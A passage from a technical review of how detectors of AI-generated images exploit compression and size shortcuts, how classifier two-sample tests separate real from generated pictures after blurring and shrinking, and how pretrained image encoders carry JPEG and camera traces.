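| Only real photographs | −0.489 | −0.571 | 1.059 |
| Only fakes | +0.624 | +0.252 | 0.876 |

The same compression moved scores towards "real" in the detector trained with compressed real images and towards "fake" in the one trained with compressed fakes. General damage to the pictures cannot explain shifts in opposite directions. A detector trained on GenImage, where the real photographs are the compressed ones, would therefore be expected to behave as it did on the faces.

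The experiment also shows a weakness in the usual robustness test, in which researchers compress all test pictures equally and report accuracy. The two biased detectors made opposite mistakes, but their accuracies in this test were very similar.

### Testing for image size

Grommelt and colleagues next checked whether detectors did worse on real photographs that were the same size as the fakes they were trained on. They had to use detectors trained on real and fake images with equal compression, because the original ones recognised nearly all of GenImage's JPEG photographs as real, whatever their size.

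The detector trained on BigGAN's 128-pixel images made most of its mistakes on photographs with a side of 100 to 150 pixels. The detector trained on ADM's 256-pixel images did worse on photographs of about that size or slightly larger, and the Midjourney detector did worse on large ones. The detector trained on Stable Diffusion's images, which are about as large as most of the photographs, showed no clear trend.

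Detectors that use size would likely produce this pattern, but it is weaker evidence than the face experiment. Small and large photographs on the web may also differ in subject or quality, and some of the size ranges contained very few pictures. Changing the size of the same picture is a stronger test.

In *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, Sundara Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2025) resized 500 photographs and 500 Stable Diffusion images, all originally 512 pixels wide, to between 128 and 1,024 pixels and tested a well-known detector from 2022 on them. The detector's training data consisted of 256-pixel fakes and photographs that were often larger. Its training routine took a random crop of each picture and resized it to 256 pixels, which sometimes shrank photographs but only ever enlarged fakes.

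The detector had learned this difference. When the researchers shrank the fakes, its scores quickly moved towards "real", and when they enlarged the photographs, its scores moved towards "fake". The result for the shrunken fakes is ambiguous on its own, since shrinking can also destroy traces of generation. The result for the enlarged photographs is stronger evidence because, like the compressed faces, they never contained such traces.

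### Training with equal compression and size

To remove the compression bias from GenImage, Grommelt and colleagues kept only the real photographs with JPEG quality 96 and compressed an equal number of fakes at the same quality. They then trained new detectors. The table shows average accuracy on compressed test pictures over all combinations of generators.

| Test quality | Trained on original GenImage | Trained with equal compression |
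|---|---|---|
| 95 | 53.91% | 67.17% |
| 80 | 50.62% | 59.37% |
| 60 | 50.58% | 55.07% |

The gain at quality 95 shows that the shortcut caused much of the original failure. But the new detectors still did badly at quality 60, either because strong compression destroys traces of generation or because they had trained only at quality 96. Results varied a lot between generators. The detector trained on BigGAN, which had called every compressed picture real at quality 95, lost hardly any accuracy down to quality 60 after the repair.

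To equalise size as well, the researchers kept only photographs with both sides between 450 and 550 pixels and paired them with fakes from the three generators that produce 512-pixel images. They used the same number of real and generated images for each ImageNet class. The training set shrank from about 320,000 images to 75,000, but average accuracy across the eight generators rose from 71.68% to 82.74% for ResNet-50 and from 74.09% to 85.83% for Swin-T, a vision transformer.

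These gains come from the whole set of changes, so they don't show how much size contributed. The comparison also slightly favored the original detectors, which were evidently tested on uncompressed fakes and could still use the shortcut. The researchers compressed the fakes at quality 96 when testing the repaired detectors.

Accuracy did fall in one case, where detectors trained on Stable Diffusion became about 7 points worse at recognising images from Wukong, a generator new to them whose images are also 512 pixels wide. Some of their earlier success on Wukong had probably come from recognising that size.

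### Why random compression is not enough

A common precaution is to compress the training images as JPEGs at random quality settings. Grommelt and colleagues accept that this helps, but argue that it only makes the real and generated images overlap more, without removing the difference between them. The real photographs were already JPEGs, so they are compressed twice, while the generated images are compressed once.

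A second compression does not erase the first, as the hospital example in the previous section showed. Across many coefficients, the two leave a recognisable pattern. With JPEG's standard step sizes, the finest wave pattern in a block has a step of 8 at quality 96 and 12 at quality 94. Compressing a fake once at quality 94 rounds its coefficients for that wave pattern to the nearest multiple of 12. In a photograph already saved at quality 96, those coefficients are all multiples of 8, which a second compression at quality 94 then rounds to multiples of 12. The table shows which original coefficients end up at each stored value, assuming the blocks line up and ignoring the rounding of pixels between the two saves.

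| Stored value | Quality 94 only | Quality 96, then 94 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 to 18 | 4 to 20 |
| 24 | 18 to 30 | 20 to 28 |
| 36 | 30 to 42 | 28 to 44 |
| 48 | 42 to 54 | 44 to 52 |

After one compression, every stored value covers a range of 12. After two, the ranges alternate between 16 and 8, so the values 12 and 36 are overrepresented and 24 and 48 are underrepresented. A classifier could learn this alternation even though the once-compressed and twice-compressed files now have the same quality setting. Selecting photographs already at quality 96, and compressing only the fakes, avoids the problem.

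Grommelt and colleagues did not measure how much double compression affects a detector in practice. Ricker and colleagues found that random compression worked well, but they started with uncompressed pictures in both classes, so neither class was compressed twice. Ricker and colleagues also tested AIDE, a published detector trained on ImageNet photographs and Stable Diffusion images. Guillaro and colleagues list AIDE among the detectors trained with augmentation (artificial changes to the training pictures), yet compression still moved its scores strongly towards "real". Double compression may be one reason, but AIDE also relies on high-frequency patterns, which JPEG changes directly.

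### Aligned training sets

Sundara Rajan and colleagues tried to remove all such differences at once by making each fake from a real photograph. Generators such as Stable Diffusion create a picture as a compact code, which a decoder turns into pixels. The decoder is half of an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to encode a picture and rebuild it. The researchers passed each photograph through the autoencoder and used the rebuilt copy as the fake. The copy has the same content and size as the original, but it should carry the same traces that the decoder leaves in these generators' ordinary output.

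The resulting detector was much less sensitive to resizing than the 2022 one. It also needed less data. With 1,000 training pictures of each class, it caught 83% of fakes at a false-alarm rate of 5%, compared with 47% for the older approach.

However, the copies lacked the traces of WebP, another compressed format in which some of the training photographs had been saved. When the researchers compressed Stable Diffusion images as WebP, the detector increasingly classified them as real. As a check, they trained another detector on abstract patterns that were drawn by short computer programs and had never been compressed, and on rebuilt copies of these patterns. This detector was much more robust to WebP, which supports the explanation that the first had learned to associate WebP traces with real photographs.

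Duan repeated parts of this work in *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (December 2025). In Duan's test, the published detector caught 25.6% of FLUX images, close to the 25.9% in the original paper. Aligning the training data had therefore not solved the problem of unfamiliar generators such as FLUX, which has a very different autoencoder. Duan also trained a new detector on copies of images made with FLUX's autoencoder. It caught 98.3% of FLUX images but only 0.1% of those from SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion.

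Duan also deliberately introduced a compression cue by training a detector on compressed photographs and uncompressed copies. The table compares the accuracy of this detector and one trained on the photographs without the extra compression.

| Photographs in training | Real | Real, compressed | Fake | Fake, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not compressed further | 92.1% | 97.5% | 99.3% | 3.2% |
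| Compressed | 26.6% | 83.1% | 100% | 21% |

Compression had a large influence on the second detector, which classified 73% of real photographs as fake without compression and only 17% with it. Duan concludes that this detector relied completely on compression, but that is too strong, because it still made mistakes in both directions that a pure JPEG detector would not make. The results for fakes do not support the conclusion either, because the first detector did even worse on compressed fakes.

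The first detector's failure on compressed fakes suggests that rebuilding a photograph may itself create a format bias. Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* that JPEG compression removes some of a photograph's fine detail, and the autoencoder fills in new detail when it rebuilds the picture. The fake has stronger high frequencies than the original, and a detector can learn to associate these stronger frequencies with fakes.

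To fix this, they replace the highest-frequency coefficients of the rebuilt copy with those of the real photograph, then blend the two pictures slightly. They tested this on a version of GenImage whose fakes they had compressed at quality 96. A detector trained on ordinary rebuilt copies scored 86.2%, and one with the same architecture trained on the corrected copies scored 95.5%. This is good evidence that the correction helps, although the blending may account for some of the gain.

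The published detector of Sundara Rajan and colleagues scored 79.0% on the same test. It was almost perfect on Stable Diffusion but near chance on BigGAN, which does not use such an autoencoder. When real and generated images are compressed equally, a low average can therefore result from unfamiliar generators as well as from the detector losing compression as a shortcut.

Guillaro and colleagues call their own approach "bias-free". They also start from real photographs, but run Stable Diffusion's full generation process on them to reproduce the same scene. They then add versions in which the generator has replaced an object. They made 309,102 fakes from 51,517 photographs and trained the detector on large, unresized crops to preserve fine traces.

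Aligning the training pictures raised accuracy much more than AUC. A detector trained on fakes generated from text descriptions had an average AUC of 0.935 on recent generators and social media pictures, but an accuracy of only 61.9%. With rebuilt copies as fakes, the AUC rose to 0.946 and the accuracy to 80.7%. The first detector already ranked fakes above real photographs fairly well, but its scores were often on the wrong side of the fixed threshold. The full method reached an accuracy of 96.4%. On a version of GenImage with compressed fakes, it scored 89.3%, while the best of 15 other detectors scored 79.0% and several were close to 50%.

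Ricker and colleagues tested Guillaro's "bias-free" detector and five others for six kinds of bias and found none completely unbiased, so the name is a slight overstatement. Guillaro's detector was stable under light and moderate JPEG compression on their main dataset, but less so on a second one, and shrinking the images also affected its scores.

### Real photographs compressed with JPEG AI

Equalising JPEG compression does not prepare a detector for new kinds of compression. JPEG AI, an international standard published in February 2025, uses neural networks to encode a picture and rebuild it. Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues (2024), in *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?*, found that the JPEG AI decoder leaves regular frequency patterns similar to but weaker than those left by image generators.

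They tested nine detectors on pictures compressed with ordinary JPEG and with JPEG AI. The table gives median error rates calculated from their results for each detector. Fewer bits per pixel mean stronger compression, and an uncompressed colour picture normally has 24.

| Compression | Real photographs called fake | Fakes called real |
|---|---|---|
| Original files | 4% | 23% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 2% | 48% |
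| JPEG, quality 65 | 3% | 55% |
| JPEG AI, 1 bit per pixel | 8% | 26% |
| JPEG AI, 0.5 bits per pixel | 38% | 22% |
| JPEG AI, 0.12 bits per pixel | 72% | 7% |

JPEG mainly made detectors miss fakes, while strong JPEG AI compression mainly made them call real photographs fake. Detectors varied widely. One called 97% of real photographs fake even at 1 bit per pixel, and missed 95% of fakes at JPEG quality 95.

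The false alarms have a different cause from the bias in GenImage. A detector that recognises the traces of a neural decoder may be using the evidence its developers intended. But a real photograph compressed with JPEG AI can contain similar traces, so the traces are no longer reliable evidence that a picture was generated.

Cannas and colleagues retrained one detector with JPEG AI versions of 20% of its training pictures. At 1 bit per pixel, the share of real photographs it labelled fake fell from 32% to 16%, but the share of fakes it missed rose from 26% to 30%. At 0.12 bits per pixel, it still labelled 65% of real photographs fake, down from 96%. More training data might help further, but strong compression may remove some of what distinguishes a photograph from a generated picture.

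### Biases in newer benchmarks

Many researchers now check for format bias, but their fixes vary in quality. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) saves every image in its dataset using the same JPEG process and quantisation tables. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) converts all its videos to H.264. Both steps remove format differences between the final files, but traces of earlier compression can survive, as the double-compression example shows.

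Other recent work still uses different file formats for real and fake images. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) follows an older benchmark in pairing JPEG photographs with PNG fakes in its main experiments. The researchers also retrained their detector on PNG files only and found that it still worked well on PNG and JPEG test pictures. This control is useful if the PNG photographs had not previously been JPEGs.

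*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a set of real and artificial faces in which all the real pictures checked share one JPEG quantisation table and all the fakes share another. A program could therefore separate them using only the file header. One detector had an AUC of 0.9961 on this set, and the researchers acknowledge they cannot tell how much of that score is due to the difference in compression.

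Guillaro and colleagues used the Synthbuster benchmark because its pictures were supposedly uncompressed, but Ricker and colleagues point out that its images from Adobe's Firefly generator were JPEGs saved as PNG files. This may explain why, in Guillaro's tests, a detector called NPR had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on real and fake pictures) of 0.4% on Firefly and about 50% on SDXL. To score 0.4%, NPR must have labelled almost all the uncompressed photographs fake and almost all the Firefly images real. The rule "JPEG means real" would produce both scores. Chen and colleagues got 46.5% for NPR on Firefly, so the result seems to depend on details of the test, but they found a similar reversal for another detector, SAFE, which scored 10.3%.

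The effect of a biased test set also depends on how the detector works. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, studied methods that compute a score from existing networks. These methods aren't trained on real and fake pictures, so they could not have learned GenImage's shortcut. Saving all the test pictures at JPEG quality 95 changed their overall AUCs by at most 0.01. It had more effect on a robustness test, in which compressing the original files at quality 50 appeared to raise one method's AUC from 0.740 to 0.762. When the researchers first saved all the pictures at quality 95, the increase was half as large, and nearly all of it came from BigGAN's small images.

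Real and generated images can still differ in other ways when their compression and size are matched. Grommelt and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion was trained on a different collection of photographs than the ImageNet pictures its images are compared with, so a detector might learn the style of each collection. Some generators also add an invisible watermark to their output. The researchers recommend training each detector on the photographs used to train the generator, but this is often impossible because many companies do not publish their training data.

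## Telling real from generated images after heavy blurring and shrinking

Many detectors of generated images fail on compressed or resized images, but these images may still contain evidence that the detectors never learned to use. In *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images*, Rafi, Rosa and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which this evidence disappears. They degraded real and generated images in the same way, trained a new classifier at each level of degradation, and measured how often it told the two apart.

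The classifiers could still separate real from generated faces in 16 × 16 thumbnails and, less reliably, at 4 × 4. Accuracy was often higher on GenImage, which has more varied pictures, but its real and generated images also differ in ways that have little to do with generation errors.

### The classifier two-sample test

A two-sample test is a statistical test of whether two sets of examples could have come from the same source. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) analyses a version that uses a classifier. The experimenter trains the classifier on some of the images from both sets to recognise which set each image came from, then scores it on the rest. If both sets came from the same source, the labels are arbitrary and the classifier should be right about half the time.

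By luck alone, accuracy on n test images varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). The face experiments had 28,000 test images, which makes this 0.3 percentage points. Rafi and colleagues describe accuracies of 50% to 55% as around chance, but their lowest result on these faces, 52.6%, is more than eight standard deviations above it. (They report the best of three classifiers, which raises the figure slightly, but not nearly enough to explain this.)

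They define the distance between the real set R and the generated set F as

d = max |E_R[h(X)] − E_F[h(X)]|,

where h(X) is a classifier's answer for image X, E is the average over a set, and the maximum is over all the classifiers tried. If the answer is 1 for "real" and 0 for "fake" and the sets are equally large, a classifier that beats chance gives a distance of 2 × accuracy − 1. An accuracy of 86.2% gives 0.72, and 58.4% gives 0.17. A classifier would reach 58.4% if it recognised 17% of the images with certainty and guessed the rest.

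Accuracy near 50% doesn't prove that the two sets of images are the same, because a better classifier might separate them. A ResNet-50 trained by You and colleagues to tell CIFAR-10 photographs from the output of U-ViT, an image generator, scored 56.7% when trained from scratch and 99.9% when pretrained on ImageNet. Rafi and colleagues also saw a large improvement with a vision transformer tested on small crops of eyes, noses and other parts of the face. It scored between 63% and 72% until they gave it smaller patches and a different training recipe, which brought it almost level with the convolutional networks.

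A small test set can also hide a difference between real and generated images. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, if a classifier's true accuracy is 51%, a test at the usual 5% significance level would detect that it is above chance about 96% of the time with 28,000 test images, but only 9% of the time with 200. A generator that reproduced real photographs with tiny random changes could also keep accuracy at chance without producing anything new. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that a large enough sample would expose a generator that had memorised its training images, because the same images would keep recurring.

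High accuracy shows that the two sets of images differ, but not how. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab ran the test directly on pixels, it separated real from generated images almost perfectly, however good the images looked, because the generators left faint checkerboard patterns. Rafi and colleagues degraded their images to remove such patterns and test whether anything else distinguished the generated images from real ones.

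### Accuracy after retraining

Rafi and colleagues used the 70,000 photographs in FFHQ, at 256 × 256 pixels, for their main face experiments. They compared these with equal numbers of faces from three generators trained on FFHQ, including StyleGAN2 and LDM, a diffusion model closely related to Stable Diffusion. From GenImage, they took about 168,000 ImageNet photographs and the output of four generators. The table gives the highest accuracy among three classifiers for the faces and the accuracy of one small DenseNet for GenImage.

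| Degradation | StyleGAN2 faces | LDM faces | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunk to 16 × 16 | 86.2% | 73.7% | 91.1% | 78.4% |
| Shrunk to 4 × 4 | 58.4% | 58.1% | 80.9% | 69.1% |
| Shrunk to 1 × 1 | 52.6% | 54.7% | 68.6% | 58.7% |
| Blur, σ = 20 | 74.0% | 64.8% | 87.5% | 74.7% |
| Blur, σ = 40 | 63.0% | 59.1% | 82.4% | 70.3% |
| JPEG, quality 5 | not tested | not tested | 75.9% | 84.3% |

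Results depended heavily on the classifier. On StyleGAN2 faces at 16 × 16, the vision transformer scored 86.2%, the DenseNet 77.6% and the ResNet 67.2%. The GenImage figures come from one small network, so they may understate how much evidence remained in the images.

The 75.9% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 at JPEG quality 5 is particularly doubtful, because the same experiment with version 1.5 gave 91.1%. *GenImage* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the training of the two versions differs only in the number of fine-tuning steps, so the 15-point gap probably reflects chance variation between training runs more than a difference between the generators.

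The blur results also need some caution, because accuracy was higher after a blur of σ = 40 than after shrinking to 4 × 4 for all seven generators in the face and GenImage experiments. The blur leaves little more than a vague gradient and should remove more than the shrinking does. One possible reason is that the classifiers received the blurred images with fractional brightness values, which can preserve very faint traces of finer patterns. Rafi and colleagues describe rounding to whole brightness levels for a separate experiment on handwritten digits, but not for the faces or GenImage.

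In a further experiment on smaller faces from the CelebA collection, one classifier scored 91.7% at σ = 10 but 96.2% at σ = 30. Blurring with σ = 10 and then with σ = 28.3 is equivalent to blurring once with σ = 30, so ideal blurring at σ = 30 cannot leave more information than at σ = 10. Either the classifier failed to use some of the information available at σ = 10, or the software's blur left a trace of its own, for example at the borders. The shrinking results are therefore easier to trust than the blurring results.

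### Fixed and retrained detectors

In apparent contrast, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *AIGI-26* that the accuracy of their detector, MAFDNet, fell from about 88% on the original images to 60% with a blur of σ = 1 and to near chance at σ = 2. MAFDNet uses fixed filters to bring out fine texture and small differences between neighbouring pixels, and combines the results with statistics on spatial frequencies. Their benchmark contains 126,600 images from 26 generators, in versions from 2025 and 2026, and an equal number of photographs on matching topics.

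These blurs are far weaker than those in the face experiments. AIGI-26 images are often about 1,000 pixels across, and MAFDNet receives only a central 256-pixel square, whereas Rafi's classifiers received the whole picture at 256 pixels. A blur of σ = 20 on a 256-pixel picture covers as much of the scene as σ = 80 on one 1,024 pixels wide, which is 40 times as wide as the blur that made MAFDNet fail.

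Both results can be true because MAFDNet learned from sharp images and was then tested on blurred ones. Its filters emphasise detail at the scale of a wave with a period of 4 pixels. By the formula in the first section, a blur of σ = 1 reduces such a wave to 29% of its strength, and σ = 2 reduces it to 0.7%. Rafi's classifiers trained on blurred images, so they could learn to use whatever coarser differences remained.

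The two experiments also used different generators, photographs and crops, so on their own they don't show how much retraining matters. Zhu and colleagues made a closer comparison by training detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images from GenImage and degrading only the test images. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 99.9% on the original images. CNNSpot has the same architecture, but half its training images were blurred by up to σ = 3 and half were compressed as JPEGs.

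| Test images | Ordinary ResNet-50 | CNNSpot |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 65 | 51.9% | 97.3% |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 51.2% | 97.3% |
| Blur, σ = 3 | 97.9% | 97.4% |
| Blur, σ = 5 | 69.4% | 77.9% |
| Shrunk to 112 pixels | 96.2% | 50.0% |
| Shrunk to 64 pixels | 57.4% | 50.0% |

The ordinary detector was close to guessing at JPEG quality 30, while Rafi and colleagues' retrained classifier scored 94.8% on images from the same generator at quality 25. Lost information therefore can't explain the ordinary detector's failure. That detector had probably learned to treat JPEG compression as a sign of a real photograph, as other detectors trained on GenImage did. The comparison isn't exact, because Rafi and colleagues prepared the images differently, but the gap of more than 40 points is too large for that to matter much.

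CNNSpot handled JPEG compression well but did no better than chance on shrunken images, even at 112 pixels, where the ordinary detector did well. A detector in *MiraGe* (2025) was trained on images that had been blurred, compressed, resized and altered in several other ways. It averaged 91.9% across the same six tests, compared with 70.6% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

Training a new classifier on blurred AIGI-26 images would show how much of MAFDNet's loss is due to missing information. Such a classifier might do considerably worse than Rafi's, because a small crop from the middle leaves out the picture's overall layout, and matching the topics of the photographs and generated images removes some of the differences in content.

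### Differences in GenImage besides generation errors

To deal with the format and size biases in GenImage, Rafi and colleagues cropped each photograph to a central square, resized all the images to 256 pixels with the same filter, and saved them as PNG files. The final files had the same size and format, but the photographs had already been through JPEG compression and needed less shrinking than the generated images. A typical photograph was shrunk by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 2 for Stable Diffusion images and 4 for Midjourney images.

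Both differences leave traces in fine detail, so they could explain part of the accuracy wherever that detail survives, such as the 93.2% that the classifier reached with only a 16 × 16 crop from the centre of Midjourney images. The JPEG results are also suspect, because the test compressed the photographs for a second time and the generated images for the first. Rafi and colleagues also trained the same network to separate two random halves of the photographs, but both halves have the same history, so this control couldn't reveal the problem.

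Earlier compression and unequal shrinking are unlikely to explain the results on thumbnails. Shrinking a typical photograph to 16 × 16 removes patterns that repeat at intervals shorter than about 47 original pixels, and JPEG blocks are only 8 pixels wide. Compression also changes each block's average brightness, but at quality 96, the usual setting for these photographs, rounding shifts it by at most one sixteenth of a brightness level.

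Cropping may have introduced a coarser difference. Cropping a 500 × 375 pixel photograph to a central square removes a quarter of the picture, so the subject fills more of the frame and may be cut off at the sides. The generated images were already square and needed no cropping. A classifier could detect this difference in framing even in a very small thumbnail.

At 1 × 1, each picture is a single colour described by three numbers. The classifier still recognised Stable Diffusion 1.4 images with 68.6% accuracy, so the real and generated sets must differ in overall brightness or colour. A single pixel from the centre gave only 58.7%, which suggests that the software averaged the whole picture rather than just sampling the middle.

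Part of this difference may be a real fault in the generator. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* that a design error largely restricts Stable Diffusion to pictures of medium brightness. Suppose the average brightness of the pictures in each set follows a bell curve with the same centre, but the curve for photographs is twice as wide. Calling every very dark or very bright picture real, and the rest generated, would then be about 66% accurate, which is close to the observed figure, although the actual widths may be quite different. *CoDA* (2026) also reports systematic differences in colour statistics between real and generated images, even in controlled one-to-one comparisons.

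The choice of pictures could have the same effect. GenImage has about equal numbers of real and generated images in each ImageNet class, but Zhu and colleagues made most of the generated ones with only the prompt "photo of" followed by the class name. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine, so that prompt is ambiguous. Stable Diffusion was also trained on a different collection of pictures, some selected for their appearance, which could affect lighting, background and framing.

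In the study by You and colleagues, classifiers did poorly with only the lowest frequencies. The study avoided much of this problem by testing a version of U-ViT trained on ImageNet itself. Its strictest filter kept waves with periods of about 26 pixels or more on a 256-pixel picture, roughly what a 20 × 20 thumbnail can hold. Rafi's classifier reached 91.1% on Stable Diffusion pictures at an even coarser 16 × 16. The contrast suggests that much of the coarse difference in GenImage comes from comparing Stable Diffusion with photographs it wasn't trained to imitate, although U-ViT may just be better at reproducing coarse content.

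Another way to control for content is to have a generator make a close copy of each photograph. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) combines the low frequencies of each photograph with the high frequencies of its copy, and vice versa. It reports that the detectors' answers mainly followed the low frequencies. However, the answers kept changing until the cut-off reached 0.25 cycles per pixel (a period of 4 pixels), so "low" here includes fairly fine detail. This is good evidence that generated images differ from photographs in more than their finest detail, but it doesn't show that they differ at the scale of a 4 × 4 thumbnail.

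### Faces and the level of the errors

The FFHQ results are clearer evidence of generation errors, because the generators learned from the same collection of photographs that the classifiers had to tell apart from generated images. Rafi and colleagues also turned off truncation, a common setting that makes generated faces more typical and less varied. If different software had resized the photographs and the generators' training copies, most of the resulting traces would be too fine to survive in a 16 × 16 thumbnail.

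Under these conditions, a classifier given a single averaged pixel scored only 54.7% for LDM, compared with 68.6% for the related Stable Diffusion on GenImage. The comparison is rough because faces vary less than ImageNet pictures, but it fits the view that much of the colour difference in GenImage comes from the choice of pictures. The scores at 16 × 16, 86.2% for StyleGAN2 and 73.7% for LDM, are much harder to explain by the choice of pictures, so these generators seem to make errors in the coarse content of faces.

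The errors become harder to detect as the images get coarser. On the distance scale from 0 to 1, StyleGAN2's score falls from 0.72 at 16 × 16 to 0.17 at 4 × 4 and 0.05 at a single pixel. Real and generated CelebA faces remain much easier to tell apart, with about 90% accuracy at 4 × 4. But the generated faces came from DCGAN, a much older generator that Rafi and colleagues trained for only 10 passes through the photographs, so this result is weak evidence about better generators.

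Rafi and colleagues conclude that the errors in generated images range from low level to very high level. Part of their evidence comes from classifiers that received only a simplified description of each face. For StyleGAN2, accuracy was 91.7% with an edge map, 76.1% with a map of regions such as hair and nose, and 78.3% with the positions of 68 facial landmarks.

These descriptions don't fully separate high-level errors from low-level ones. An edge detector responds directly to fine detail, which may be why LDM's faces were 99.8% recognisable from edges but only 73.7% at 16 × 16. Other neural networks produced the region maps and landmarks, and slight flaws in the pixels could have shifted those networks' output. Blurring the faces before extracting the landmarks would help show whether the generator had put the features in the wrong places.

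The thumbnails don't have this problem, but a coarse difference isn't necessarily a high-level one. It could be a slightly unusual background colour or direction of light, with nothing wrong in the face. The test also compares whole sets of images, so if 20% of the real portraits had dark backgrounds and only 10% of the generated ones did, a classifier could do better than chance even if each generated portrait looked normal.

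The conclusion that generated images are much further from real ones than people think also depends on the generators tested. StyleGAN2 dates from 2020, and the Midjourney images in GenImage come from version 5, released in 2023. AIGI-26 covers much newer generators, but its blur tests used detectors trained on sharp images, so those tests don't show whether the coarse errors have disappeared.

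## JPEG settings as a hidden clue in ImageNet and in pretrained image encoders

Many widely used models are sensitive to JPEG settings, even when people can't see the difference. Detectors of generated images learned to recognise JPEG compression because their training data had compressed pictures in one class and uncompressed ones in the other. ImageNet has no such clear division, so a network trained on it gains much less from detecting how a file was compressed.

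An encoder is the part of a model that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Developers often take an encoder that somebody else trained and use it unchanged ("frozen"). In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 frozen encoders and found traces of compression, resizing and cameras in their embeddings. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) argued that the cause is shortcut learning, meaning that JPEG and camera settings correlate with what a picture shows and encoders learn to use the correlation.

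### Reading traces from embeddings

Of the 47 encoders, 24 learned from captioned pictures, as CLIP did, and 11 from ImageNet's class labels. The other 12, including DINOv2, were self-supervised, meaning they learned without labels or captions, for example by matching differently altered versions of the same picture.

Ramos and colleagues recompressed ImageNet pictures with JPEG settings chosen at random from six combinations of quality (75, 85 or 95) and colour resolution (full or reduced). They then trained a linear classifier to predict the setting from a picture's embedding, much as other researchers had tested diagnostic networks for information about race. A linear classifier only computes weighted sums of the embedding's numbers, so if it succeeds, the embedding must already contain the information in an accessible form.

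With some of the caption-trained encoders, it identified the right JPEG setting more than 80% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. It was also more than 80% accurate at distinguishing three strengths of sharpening, and at detecting whether software had halved, doubled or kept the picture's size. The interpolation method used in resizing was harder to identify, but accuracy with the best encoders was still well above the 25% expected from guessing. Self-supervised encoders generally carried the weakest traces. Among encoders trained on class labels, the ConvNeXt models carried strong traces, so the effect does not require training on captions.

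Camera settings are harder to test because they depend on the subject. If photographers use long lenses for birds, a classifier could identify the lens by recognising the bird. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr with their Exif data, the record of the camera and its settings stored in each file. They then covered the central 95% of each picture, leaving a thin border in which encoders could recognise very little, and made sure that no photographer had pictures in both the training and test sets. From the border alone, the classifier identified the manufacturer with over 20% accuracy using every caption-trained encoder, and with over 30% using some. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would give 11%.

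In the first published version of this experiment, the self-supervised encoders seemed to carry almost no camera traces, possibly because of how the pictures were cropped. The researchers masked the central 90% of the original picture before each encoder's usual preparation. If the mask keeps the picture's proportions, the visible border is about 2.6% of the width on each side. The standard central crop removes at least 6% on each side, so an encoder given this crop would have received only the mask. The later version gave all the encoders the same crop and applied the mask afterwards. Self-supervised encoders then did best on some camera attributes, and the gaps between the three groups narrowed.

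### The nearest-neighbour test

To check whether these traces affect classification, Ramos and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a picture based on the classes of the ten training pictures with the most similar embeddings. For each test picture, they tried several arrangements of JPEG settings across the training pictures.

| Arrangement | Training pictures of the same class | Training pictures of other classes |
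|---|---|---|
| Baseline | same setting as the test picture | same setting |
| Helpful | same setting | different setting |
| Harmful | different setting | same setting |
| All different | different setting | different setting |

Ramos and colleagues used a caption-trained ConvNeXt to find the ten nearest neighbours of one test picture. Four belonged to the right class at baseline, eight with the helpful arrangement and two with the harmful one. The typical effect is smaller, because this was a single picture and one of the most affected encoders. They give average accuracies only as plots, which show the same order of sensitivity as before, with caption-trained encoders the most affected and self-supervised ones the least. For an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Stojnić and colleagues later measured an average gap of 2.7 percentage points between the helpful and harmful arrangements.

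When all the training pictures had a different JPEG setting from the test picture, accuracy was usually only slightly below the baseline. A simple model explains why. Suppose that sharing a class raises the similarity of two embeddings by 0.10, and sharing a JPEG setting raises it by 0.06. The right class is then ahead by 0.16 in the helpful arrangement and by only 0.04 in the harmful one. When no training picture shares the test picture's setting, none gets the extra 0.06, so the right class is ahead by 0.10, as at baseline.

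A model can therefore pass the usual robustness test and still depend on JPEG settings when those settings differ between classes. The helpful and harmful arrangements are extreme, since they need a separate training set for each test picture. Real collections would usually fall between them.

### The same scene taken with two cameras

Ramos and colleagues ran a similar test with cameras. They photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They kept the angle the same, used no flash and left exposure and white balance on automatic. They then used the encoder to search a collection for each photograph's partner, much as Thiringer and colleagues searched for the same tissue slide from another scanner.

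The partner always came from the other type of camera. When the rest of the collection did too, some encoders found the partner almost every time. When the rest came from the same type of camera as the first photograph, one of these encoders found the partner in fewer than 85% of searches. In the other searches, it rated a picture of something else as more similar than the picture of the same scene. All the encoders did worse in this condition, and the accuracy of the caption-trained ones generally dropped the most.

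The test shows that the type of camera affects similarity, but not that invisible traces cause the effect. The cameras included a compact from 2006 and a phone from 2023, and photographs from these devices can differ visibly in colour, contrast, sharpness and how much of the scene is in focus. The JPEG experiment better isolates the effect of invisible traces, because it changes only the compression of the same files, and the changes at quality 75 to 95 are usually hard to see.

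### Measuring the correlation with Cramér's V

Ramos and colleagues could not say where the sensitivity came from, partly because many encoders were trained on private data. Stojnić and colleagues began with ImageNet, where they could measure how strongly JPEG settings are associated with class labels. They used Cramér's V, which is 0 when two sets of categories are unrelated and 1 when the association is complete.

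Take 200 pictures saved at two quality settings.

| | Quality 75 | Quality 95 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 60 | 40 | 100 |
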